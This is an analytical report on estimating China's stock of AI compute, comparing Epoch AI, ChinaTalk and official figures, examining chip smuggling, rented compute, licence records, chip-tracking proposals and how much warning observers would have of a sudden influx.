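Most of the disagreement between Epoch AI and ChinaTalk comes from what each counted. Epoch AI's 5% leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from every domestic maker except Huawei. The table adds these one at a time, using ChinaTalk's figures where Epoch AI has none, which brings the two totals together.

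| Million H100e | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Huawei chips | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Other domestic chips | 0.20 (borrowed) | 0.20 |
| Chips in China | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 (borrowed) | 1.03 |
| Total | 2.94 | 2.84 |

ChinaTalk's headline estimate is 2.7 times Epoch AI's, but their estimates for chips in China differ by only about 5%. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because ChinaTalk took its counts of lawful imports and Huawei chips largely from Epoch AI. The two made separate estimates only for smuggled chips, and those differ by almost half.

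The 1.91 million is 9.6% of the world total, close to the 10% that Epoch AI later got from customs data. Whether the two estimates agree depends on when the customs data end. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the cumulative world total grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 32 million H100e by mid-2026, and a 10% share would be 3.2 million. China would then have gained 1.3 million H100e in six months, far more than the known routes can explain. Because the total grows this fast, a percentage share is a poor way to track China's compute unless it comes with an end date.

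CAICT's 20% is high for a different reason, mainly because it estimates much less compute outside China than Epoch AI does. Its figure for China is unremarkable, but its world total is only about 3.9 million H100e, less than a third of what Epoch AI's numbers imply for mid-2025. Dividing CAICT's Chinese total by Epoch AI's world total lowers China's share from 20% to about 6%.

### Two estimates of 2.8 million

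ChinaTalk's supply and demand estimates came out almost equal, at 2.7 and 2.8 million, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that they might be on the right track. The match is weak evidence, both because of the problems with the demand method and because a match this close would be mostly luck even if both methods were sound. If both published ranges are 90% ranges and the errors are independent and lognormal, two such estimates would differ by more than a third about half the time, and would be this close only about 7% of the time.

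The two figures may not cover the same chips either. ChinaTalk's demand estimate has a final step that divides by the share of "every chip China has ever purchased" that is working at a given moment. Read literally, that excludes rented chips, so the estimate should be compared with the 1.8 million chips inside China, and it is about 54% too high. Correcting its apparent double count of idle time would instead give 1.4 million, which is 23% too low. The demand estimate can therefore rule out a Chinese stock of a few hundred thousand H100e or of ten million, but little else.

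### The official total

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's supply-side article asked whether the estimate was affected by a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. This was probably the speech that Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave at the China Development Forum on 23 March, which Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026) describes. The comment doesn't give the numerical precision, which matters a lot because 1.59 million petaFLOPS at 8 bits would be only about 800,000 H100e. The agency's annual report, published in June, gives the same number and labels it FP16 (16-bit arithmetic), according to a Xinhua summary on Huanqiu.

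At 16-bit precision, the official total is about 1.6 million H100e, 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips in China. That is reasonably close, given that ChinaTalk built its count from sales estimates and a simulation of smuggling. This comparison is the only check that doesn't depend on Epoch AI's data.

The official total is almost no help in estimating smuggling. It is 18% higher than ChinaTalk's count without smuggled chips, which is 1.36 million H100e. We don't know whether Chinese officials count restricted chips, or how many old or weak processors they include that ChinaTalk leaves out. The official total fits about as well with no smuggled chips as with 450,000 H100e of them.

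The official total also rose in a way that real deliveries probably can't explain. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reported 780,000 petaFLOPS (780 EFLOPS) in August 2025, so the reported total doubled in about four months. UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177% in a year, and ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座* (2026) gives 2,592 EFLOPS for September, up 146%. The table's figures for June and September 2025 are calculated from those growth rates.

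| End of | Official total, EFLOPS | Added since the previous row, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 789 | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 268,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 541,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 295,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 306,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 411,000 |

Known sources of chips seem too small to explain the apparent sudden influx in the December quarter. Nvidia sold almost no AI chips to China under licence around then, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025 averages about 120,000 H100e a quarter. Huawei would have had to supply most of the rest, but ChinaTalk credits it with only 701,000 H100e since the start of 2024.

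A more likely explanation is that officials were getting better at counting. In late December 2025 the government's national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOPS, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). By the end of March it had connected 1.37 million (CGTN, 2026). The platform therefore gained 513,000 petaFLOPS in a quarter when the official total rose by only 292,000, so at least 221,000 petaFLOPS of the newly connected capacity must have existed already. This doesn't prove that the December jump also came from better counting, but the government's view of its own stock was changing so quickly that the official series is a poor way to detect an influx.

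Comparing official reports from different years is even riskier. The National Data Administration's previous annual report, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gives 280 EFLOPS for 2024. The figure for 2025 is nearly six times as large, at 1,590, but the 2024 figure covers all computing, not just AI, and uses 32-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower than at 16 bits.

A similar confusion led some experts to speculate about a "dark pool" of Chinese compute. Chen, in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, summarises a South China Morning Post article which found that the March 2026 total was over 6,000 times higher than an estimate based on the Chinese machines in the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner, gave more ordinary reasons for the gap. China has stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines, and performance figures for AI computing are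 usually higher than those for general computing. TOP500 also ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, and most AI clusters never enter.

### Grading the forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, excluding rented chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 has about the same 8-bit speed as the B200, or 2.5 H100e, so his central forecast is about 800,000 H100e, with a range of about 375,000 to 1.5 million.

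| Source | Forecast for 2026, H100e | Evidence by December 2026, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully imported H200s (60%) | 480,000 | roughly 60,000 to 132,000 sold by late October, then a halt |
| Huawei chips made in China (25%) | 200,000 | 375,000 to 580,000, if a leaked output figure is right |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies (15%) | 120,000 | no estimate for 2026 |
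| Total | 800,000 | no full count |

The H200 part of the forecast was too high by a factor of four to eight. Washington licensed more than enough chips to meet it, but Beijing admitted few of them. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviews each purchase individually, and that most of the licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. The forecast could be considered too low if Chinese companies own the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were there and those chips count as "acquired", but Nvidia's accounts make such ownership unlikely.

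Huawei probably did better than Grunewald expected. According to Tom's Hardware, Liang Wenfeng puts Huawei's 2026 capacity at about 750,000 chips in the leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting. That would be 580,000 H100e if all the chips were 910Cs, or 375,000 if all were the newer type that Epoch AI rates at half an H100. The figure is unconfirmed, and it would halve if Liang was counting dies, since a 910C contains two. But it is plausible given ChinaTalk's count of 1.25 million Huawei chips over roughly two years, which averages about 625,000 a year.

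The forecast for smuggled and proxy-made chips also looks low. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling alone in 2025 was 480,000 H100e, four times the forecast. Grunewald may have expected lawful access to H200s to reduce smuggling, but most buyers couldn't get them lawfully.

So the forecast total may turn out fairly close even though the mix of sources was badly wrong. If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the three sources would have supplied about 700,000 to 920,000 H100e in the first nine months of the year. The official total rose by about a million over the same period. Both figures fall within Grunewald's range, and a full year at either pace would put China above his median. But the mix matters as much as the total for anyone using the forecast to anticipate a sudden influx, because licensed H200s would have appeared in Nvidia's accounts within months and smuggled chips would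 not.

### Earlier forecasts

In February 2025, IDC and Inspur estimated China's AI compute at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024 and forecast 1,037.3 for 2025, a rise of 43%, as the journalist Gu Yekai reported. Their September 2026 report implies 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 32% above the forecast. If they haven't revised the 2024 figure, compute grew 89%, about double the predicted rate.

Their new forecast of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 may already be too low, because the official total passed that level by the end of September. However, the official total for 2025 was also 16% higher than theirs, so it may cover more equipment.

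Grunewald's record on smuggling shows how much larger the errors are for hidden chips. The October 2023 forecast of 12,500 smuggled chips for 2024 is below the 90% range in the later CNAS estimate, which starts at 17,000. The CNAS figure is also an estimate, but the forecast could be right only if the true number fell outside that range.

### Revisions after new evidence

ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of smuggling in 2025 by 30% after the Supermicro indictment, but the servers in that case had been delivered before it made its first estimate. ChinaTalk deserves credit for publishing the old number along with the new one, which few others do.

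Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 15 April it removed about a million H100e from the world total, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error was about as large as Epoch AI's whole estimate for China, but correcting it moved China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. On 30 April Epoch AI made a much more important change by adding smuggled chips to its estimate for China. Adding 660,000 H100e to just over a million raises China's share from about 5% to between 8 and 9%. The world total stays the same, since Nvidia's sales already included those chips. The 5% figure is therefore out of date unless it is quoted with its date and the fact that it excludes smuggled chips.

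### Were the ranges wide enough?

ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million almost exactly matches the sums of the low and high ends of its four component estimates. Adding the ends this way assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would narrow to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range is the better choice because the component ranges leave out much of the uncertainty, including the chance that a whole route has been misunderstood. ChinaTalk claims confidence only "within an order of magnitude", which is much looser than 1.8 to 4.8 million.

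ChinaTalk's range for smuggling in 2025, 176,000 to 565,000 H100e, looks too narrow. If we treat it as lognormal, there is only about an 11% chance that the true figure is 480,000 or more, yet Epoch AI considers 480,000 the most reasonable central estimate for the same year. Epoch AI's range goes up to 1.3 million. The two teams worked from many of the same newspaper reports and court papers, so they shouldn't differ this much about which figures are unlikely.

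Most of the errors have come from underestimating chips that arrive secretly and overestimating chips that arrive openly. Analysts base their estimates of secret arrivals on cases already discovered, so the total rises as new cases are found. They overestimate open arrivals because licences and orders are visible long before deliveries, and many never lead to any. This happened with both the H20 reopening of 2025 and the H200 sales of 2026. In a year with a lot of both kinds of arrival, the two errors can cancel out in the total, as they may have done in Grunewald's forecast.

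A range of about 1.1 to 3.3 million H100e physically in China at the end of 2025 seems defensible. Its low end is the sum of the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for lawful imports and domestic chips and the widest published range for smuggling, and its high end is the sum of their high ends. The official total falls well inside this range.

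## What governments can see that outside analysts cannot

American officials can demand records that no outside analyst could get, such as licence applications, a suspect's accounts and Nvidia's files on a customer. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, recruit informants and take sharper satellite pictures than companies sell. But almost all of this stays secret, so it does little to improve public estimates. The few official figures that outsiders can check don't show that officials are much better at counting chips.

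| Government source | What it can show | Nearest public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | buyer, chip model, quantity, stated use | sellers' revenue, leaks to reporters |
| End-use checks | whether chips are at the declared address that day | satellite images of the building |
| Seized devices and papers | serial numbers, suppliers, recipients | indictments and trial records |
| Intercepts and informants | plans, undeclared deliveries | resellers who talk to journalists |

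The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department issue subpoenas, detain shipments and inspect buyers before and after delivery. The department can also set up a front company for an undercover investigation, according to govinfo's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. Grunewald and Fist point out that a smuggling case needs the names of the people involved and the serial numbers of the chips, which public sources rarely contain. Outsiders who look for such details inside China also put their Chinese contacts at risk.

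Officials can learn about a suspect company well before the public does. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Bloomberg's count of Megaspeed's imports, which showed outsiders how many chips might be missing, covered shipments through November 2025. Customs tables, however, reach everyone at the same time and cover whole trade routes instead of single suspects.

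Outsiders also have more people checking their work. Epoch AI publishes its corrections, and a reader pointed ChinaTalk to Beijing's official computing total. Far fewer people read a secret estimate, and none of them can discuss its errors in public.

### Who can release licence records

The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications, its decisions on them and evidence from investigations confidential, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand the records, but may not publish confidential ones unless the full committee determines that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest".

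Reports of the November 2026 release credited it to Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but the law doesn't let a chair decide alone to release the records. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) quotes a determination made in the committee's name. Up News Info reports that before the similar release in 2021, the committee had voted on a request from its top Republican.

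Congress had much of this information at least four months before the public did. Two senior Democrats demanded the H200 licence records in December 2025 (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of applications (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

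Congress also gets a yearly report under an August 2025 amendment. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 4815. Licensing*, the report must give the buyer, value and decision for each application, and the date, place and result of end-use checks. But it covers only companies that are in restricted states and on one of two Commerce lists, so a large buyer on neither list would be left out. Mondaq notes that the reports are confidential.

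### What the 2026 release added

Before the release, outsiders knew from Reuters that some Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but not how many chips the permissions covered. ChinaTalk had left the pending orders out of its estimate because they seemed to be "in regulatory limbo", while officials knew they had approved enough chips to raise that estimate by almost a third. Officials therefore knew much more than outsiders about permissions, but hardly more about deliveries, where the records only confirmed what Reuters had reported.

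The release also allowed outsiders to check the buyers. Every application described the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. In one, from April 2026, Nvidia asked to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState, citing an investigation by the New York Times and the intelligence company Strider Technologies, reports that the buyer's parent company is partly owned by the sister of Megaspeed's former chief executive. This doesn't show that anyone planned to divert the chips, and Commerce may have known about the connection. But a risk rating from the company seeking the sale is poor evidence, and including it in an official file doesn't make it more reliable.

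People who see only part of the licence records can also misread them. In 2021 the US Commerce Department complained that Congress had published an "arbitrary snapshot". The complaint was partly fair, because 201 of the 301 licences for suppliers to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC covered non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on a blacklist.

### Huawei's 200,000 chips

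On 12 June 2025, Kessler gave Congress a rare official estimate that outsiders can compare with their own. He said Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. ChinaTalk's count of Huawei chips averages around 625,000 a year, about three times Kessler's maximum.

Most of the difference may come from what each figure covers. Kessler spoke of production capacity, while ChinaTalk counted chips that Chinese customers had acquired, including those with dies from TSMC. Its total consists of about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two, so it required:

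600,000 × 1 + 650,000 × 2 = 1.9 million dies

If nearly all of the two million or more dies from TSMC worked, Huawei could have made every chip in ChinaTalk's count without any Chinese-made dies. SMIC did make some, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that Huawei's sales could be very high even if Chinese die production was very low.

A month later, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, used the same figure of 200,000. Tom's Hardware explains that the figure assumed SMIC had made 200,000 dies for the 910B in 2024 and could make no more than that in 2025. If Kessler's figure came from the same assumption, it was a simple extrapolation and relied little on secret intelligence. Moolenaar later wrote that Huawei's gains came from a chip illegally procured from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on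 Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. That suggests he was separating Chinese production from chips made with foreign parts.

Kessler may have been right if he meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, but his figure was probably too low by a factor of about three if he meant every Ascend that Huawei could finish in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. That gave him some reason to prefer a low figure, though he also warned them against a "false sense of security".

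The distinction matters when analysts estimate imports by subtracting domestic chips from the total. Kessler's 200,000 chips would equal about 154,000 H100e if they were all 910Cs, but ChinaTalk's count averages about 350,000 H100e a year. An analyst who treated Kessler's number as all of Huawei's deliveries would wrongly count roughly 200,000 H100e a year of domestic chips as imports, almost enough to look like an influx.

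Kessler's July 2026 description of H200 exports as "minimal" fits Nvidia's accounts better, but the word is too vague to be a demanding test.

### Official claims about DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek developed its model with Nvidia chips restricted from export to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That could be true without smuggling, because the H800s DeepSeek used for V3 are restricted now but were legal to buy until late 2023. Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek complied with the controls doesn't contradict the committee's conclusion if both refer to H800s. Proving smuggling would require evidence about chips that China could not legally buy when they were obtained, such as H100s obtained before 2026.

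In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific claim from outside government. He said his research had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Even if he is right, the companies could have rented those chips abroad.

Officials may have found evidence against DeepSeek even though Washington hasn't acted against the company. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Commerce held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to its trade blacklist because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. In a similar case, ETV Bharat reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of restricting exports to Megaspeed too late, and that President Trump suggested the delay was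 meant to protect relations with China. Senator Maria Cantwell has also demanded to know why Commerce didn't act after a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*.

### What officials have trouble seeing

BIS's six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia can check only a small part of the trade. If each officer inspected two sites a week, they would make about 600 visits a year, and an operator could move its chips after any of them. Grunewald and Fist, writing in June 2025, add that BIS reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024, and that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit BIS's investigations inside China. BIS can therefore learn from a licence who bought the chips, but it may be unable to confirm who is using them.

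Inspectors have better access in Southeast Asia, but they still depend on the host government and on the company showing them every site. Officials have scrutinised Megaspeed for years without publicly explaining what happened to its 50,000 missing chips. BIS also relies partly on violators to report themselves. Kessler told Congress that companies that had obtained restricted chips without a licence should disclose it.

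Rented compute may be the largest gap in what officials know. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026, according to Singh, while ChinaTalk's estimate is closer to 37%. With 1.8 million H100e inside China, rented compute would total about 600,000 H100e under the first estimate and 1.03 million under the second. Cloud companies' customer records could narrow that difference, but Commerce has had no general system for collecting them. ChinaTalk argues that without access to such records, the government can't know how China uses rented chips.

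Nobody outside government knows whether a good classified estimate of China's compute exists or what it contains, and secret evidence would not guarantee its accuracy. ChinaTalk can only "hope" that the government has a credible one. Grunewald and Fist urged the intelligence agencies to make export-control enforcement a top priority, which suggests that it was not one in mid-2025. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47–0 for a bill that would commission a report on China's AI capabilities (Roll Call, 2026), but this doesn't show that the agencies lacked their own estimate.

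### Proposals for new data

Several proposals would give officials some of the missing information. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Data it would create | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | attached to the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| Cloud customer identification, proposed in January 2024 | identities of cloud companies' customers | not implemented |
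| BIS rule on remote access | records of data centres' customer checks | in force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | tips from paid whistleblowers | passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House |
| Notification of chip transfers, from Grunewald and Fist | a record of each export, re-export and change of owner | recommendation only |

The Chip Security Act is the closest to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders have cleared it for inclusion in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

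In the strictest form of location checking, a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, that would rule out China. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. A smuggler can hide a chip's location by disconnecting it, but officials would learn which chip had stopped replying and when.

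The act may not require anything this strict. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the draft would also accept inspections or statements from companies. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the version the House committee passed in March didn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it let Commerce waive some of the rules.

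Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version of the act calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. That version also gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on exports and transfers, and it would reveal little about chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

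The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. This makes it hard to believe that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show that the software would work against an owner who wants to hide a chip.

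Reporting cloud customers raises different objections. ChinaTalk supports it but acknowledges that it risks customers' privacy and could expose cloud companies to legal liability. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence package, also has provisions on remote access. Either could settle the doubts about BIS's legal authority over rented compute.

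Whistleblowers could reveal what pings and customer lists would not, such as false paperwork. The Senate's bill would give them 10 to 30% of the fines from successful cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Most of this new information would stay inside the government. The Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality rules already cover records that companies submit under its reporting requirements, so officials could learn much more about China's compute while public estimates stayed as uncertain as they are now. Commerce could avoid this by publishing a quarterly total of the compute Chinese companies rent, without naming customers.

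## How much warning observers would have

A count of new chips is a warning only if it comes out before the chips have been used to produce a better model. For outside observers, that depends mostly on how the state got access to the chips. With 100,000 licensed chips, observers would probably have two to five months' notice, by the estimates below. If the same number were smuggled or rented, the evidence would more often come out after the model was finished.

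Warning time is a subtraction:

warning time = time from arrival to capability jump − detection lag

It is negative when the jump comes before the evidence. The time from arrival to the jump has up to four parts:

time to jump = installation + training + post-training and testing + wait before release

The wait before a model's release adds warning time only for observers who care when the public gets the model. A state that wants the model for its own use, in cyber operations for instance, can start using it as soon as the developer finishes testing it.

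### From delivery to a better model

xAI reportedly took 122 days in 2024 to build its first Colossus cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, but that included converting an old factory. Operators who already have a building and power can be much quicker. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers put its newest systems, called Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware. Those customers have more practice than almost anyone, and Nvidia has a reason to advertise their best times. For a Chinese company with a finished data centre, two months seems a fair guess.

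Training time is easier to estimate. DeepSeek-V3's run took 57 days, and the example below assumes 90 days for a much larger run. There is very little evidence on how long post-training takes, because most developers don't report it. Xiaomi finished its large reinforcement-learning run in under six days.

A developer can have a model for months before releasing it. Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI chose to announce o3 early, but a developer that kept quiet could use a model internally for just as long without outsiders knowing it existed.

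The table puts these figures together. The 30 and 60 days for post-training and the 30-day wait are assumptions.

| Stage, in days | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 30 | 60 | 122 |
| Training | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Post-training and testing | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| **Ready for internal use after** | 127 | 180 | 272 |
| Wait before release | 0 | 30 | 117 |
| **Released after** | 127 | 210 | 389 |

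A developer could also skip most of this by using the new chips only to post-train a model it already has. If installation took 30 days and the run took six, as Xiaomi's did, a better model could be ready 36 days after the chips arrived.

### Detection lags compared

Most records cover a period, so the lag is longest for chips that moved at the start of that period. Nvidia's October 2026 quarter ran from 27 July to 25 October, and Nvidia published the results on 17 November. A chip sold on the first day therefore became visible 113 days later, and one sold on the last day became visible 23 days later.

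| Channel | What happened | When the public learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's export statistics | exports in April 2025 | 12 May 2025 | 12 to 41 days |
| Malaysia's trade bulletin | trade in December 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 20 to 50 days |
| Nvidia's accounts | sales from 27 July to 25 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 23 to 113 days |
| Satellite study of Horinger | Building 5 started up between May and August 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 2 to 6 months |
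| Houston smuggling case | shipments from October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 6 to 14 months |
| H200 licence records | approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
| Supermicro indictment | shipments in April and May 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 10 to 11 months |
| Malaysia–China trade gap | trade in 2024 and 2025 | September 2026 | 8 to 32 months |

FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, gives the dates for the two smuggling cases. EconoTimes gives the licence dates and notes that the published tables are dated 11 May, 192 days before the House committee released them. The lag was similar in 2021. Bloomberg reported that Congress published licences in October that the Commerce Department had granted to Huawei's and SMIC's suppliers between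 November and April.

The faster channels tend to be vaguer. Taiwan's statistics show within weeks that a lot of computers went to Malaysia, but not who will use them. An indictment names the smugglers and sometimes the buyers, but arrives most of a year late.

Official remarks can also reveal shipments quickly. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at a hearing on 14 July 2026. None had arrived by May, so the confirmation came within about two and a half months of the first delivery. But it included no quantity, and outsiders had no useful sales figure until November.

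Licences and orders are a special case because they exist before the chips move. The H200 permissions became known before any of the chips arrived, so the detection lag was negative and the warning was longer. However, many licensed chips never arrive.

### 100,000 H200s by three routes

Suppose a Chinese developer gets 100,000 H200s and uses all of them for one 90-day training run at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes:

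100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 18 times Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and a little over half its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative.

A run of that size would make a capability jump possible but wouldn't guarantee one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 less than five months after Grok 4's release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute.

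One company getting all the chips is also an extreme case. The Chinese companies that received H200s in 2026 reportedly got about 10,000 each. In 90 days, 10,000 H200s would provide 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Qwen3-Max.

The next table uses the middle schedule. For rented chips it leaves out the 60 days of installation, on the assumption that they are already running in a foreign data centre.

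| Route | Model ready | Public detection lag | Warning before internal use | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | day 180 | 23 to 113 days | 67 to 157 days | 97 to 187 days |
| Smuggled | day 180 | about 320 days | −140 days | −110 days |
| Rented | day 120 | at least 192 days | −72 days or worse | −42 days or worse |

**Licensed chips.** At $28,000 each, 100,000 H200s would bring Nvidia $2.8 billion, slightly more than all its licensed Hopper sales to China in the October quarter. Nvidia would probably disclose the sales with its quarterly results, because investors would expect an explanation. The warning estimates assume that the chips reach China on the day Nvidia books the sale. On the fast schedule, observers could have as little as 14 days of warning before internal use. If the buyer used the chips only for post-training, the warning could be −77 days, because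 the improved model would be ready on day 36 and the sale might not be public until day 113.

The 320-day lag for smuggled chips is roughly the time between the Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 and the indictment. Even on the slow schedule, the developer would have been using its model for 48 days by then, though the public release would still be 69 days away. That lag is for a scheme that investigators found. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of all diversion, which would mean that observers have had no warning of the rest.

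A sudden shipment would be easier to notice. At the server prices in the customs cases, 100,000 H200s would fill 12,500 servers worth about $3.5 billion, more than the two-year gap between Malaysia's and China's records. If smugglers moved them through Malaysia in one month, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia would roughly double, and outsiders could see that within 41 days. That would leave outsiders at least 139 days before the model was ready, but they would have to guess that the servers were going on to China. Smugglers could avoid such a spike by spreading the servers over several countries and months. Epoch AI estimates that an average of 120,000 H100e a quarter were smuggled into China in 2025, without an obvious spike in any one table.

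**Rented chips.** Renting out chips that are already installed doesn't change any country's import statistics. The 192-day figure is based on the supplier getting a licence under the new remote-access rule on the day the rental starts, and Congress publishing it as slowly as it did the last of the H200 licences. Congress may never publish it. The Commerce Department would know before the rental began, so officials would have at least 120 days' warning in a case where the public had none. If the supplier didn't apply for a licence, officials might not find out either.

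### Combining signals

Someone who watches several channels is more likely to catch an influx than someone who watches one. If the channels are independent and channel *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of revealing the influx in time, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose the chance of detecting a smuggled influx within three months is 30% from customs statistics, 30% from reporters, 20% from satellite images and 5% from court cases. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that all four fail to detect it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 37%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 63%.

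The formula overstates the chance of detection when channels share a source. Business Today, Outlook India, EconoTimes and Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* all used the same House committee release to report that Washington had approved about 880,000 chips for China. If an analyst treated them as four independent channels with a 30% chance each, the formula would give a 76% chance of detection. The true chance would still be about 30%, because none of the four would have had the figures if the committee had not published them.

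Different kinds of evidence can also fail together. A smuggler who labels servers as computer parts keeps them out of Malaysia's and China's server statistics, and hides them from any reporter who starts with those statistics. In the four-channel example, if the other three channels caught only what the best one had already caught, the true chance of detection could be as low as 30%, the same as for the best channel alone.

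Adding channels also adds false alarms. Suppose each of the four channels has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, and a real influx happens in one quarter out of 20. The table compares two rules for raising an alarm, again assuming the channels are independent.

| Rule | Real influxes caught | Quiet quarters with a false alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | 63% | 19% | 15% |
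| At least two signals | 20% | 1.4% | 42% |

Waiting for a second signal makes an alarm much more believable but misses most influxes. A sensible compromise is to investigate further after one signal and announce a suspected influx after two. The second signal should come from a different kind of record, such as a fall in prices for restricted servers inside China after a customs surge.

### False alarms

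The H200 approvals are the clearest recent example of an apparent influx that mostly didn't happen. By late October 2026, Nvidia had sold at most 15% of the approved total, so an observer who saw the approvals in May and assumed prompt delivery would have greatly overestimated the influx.

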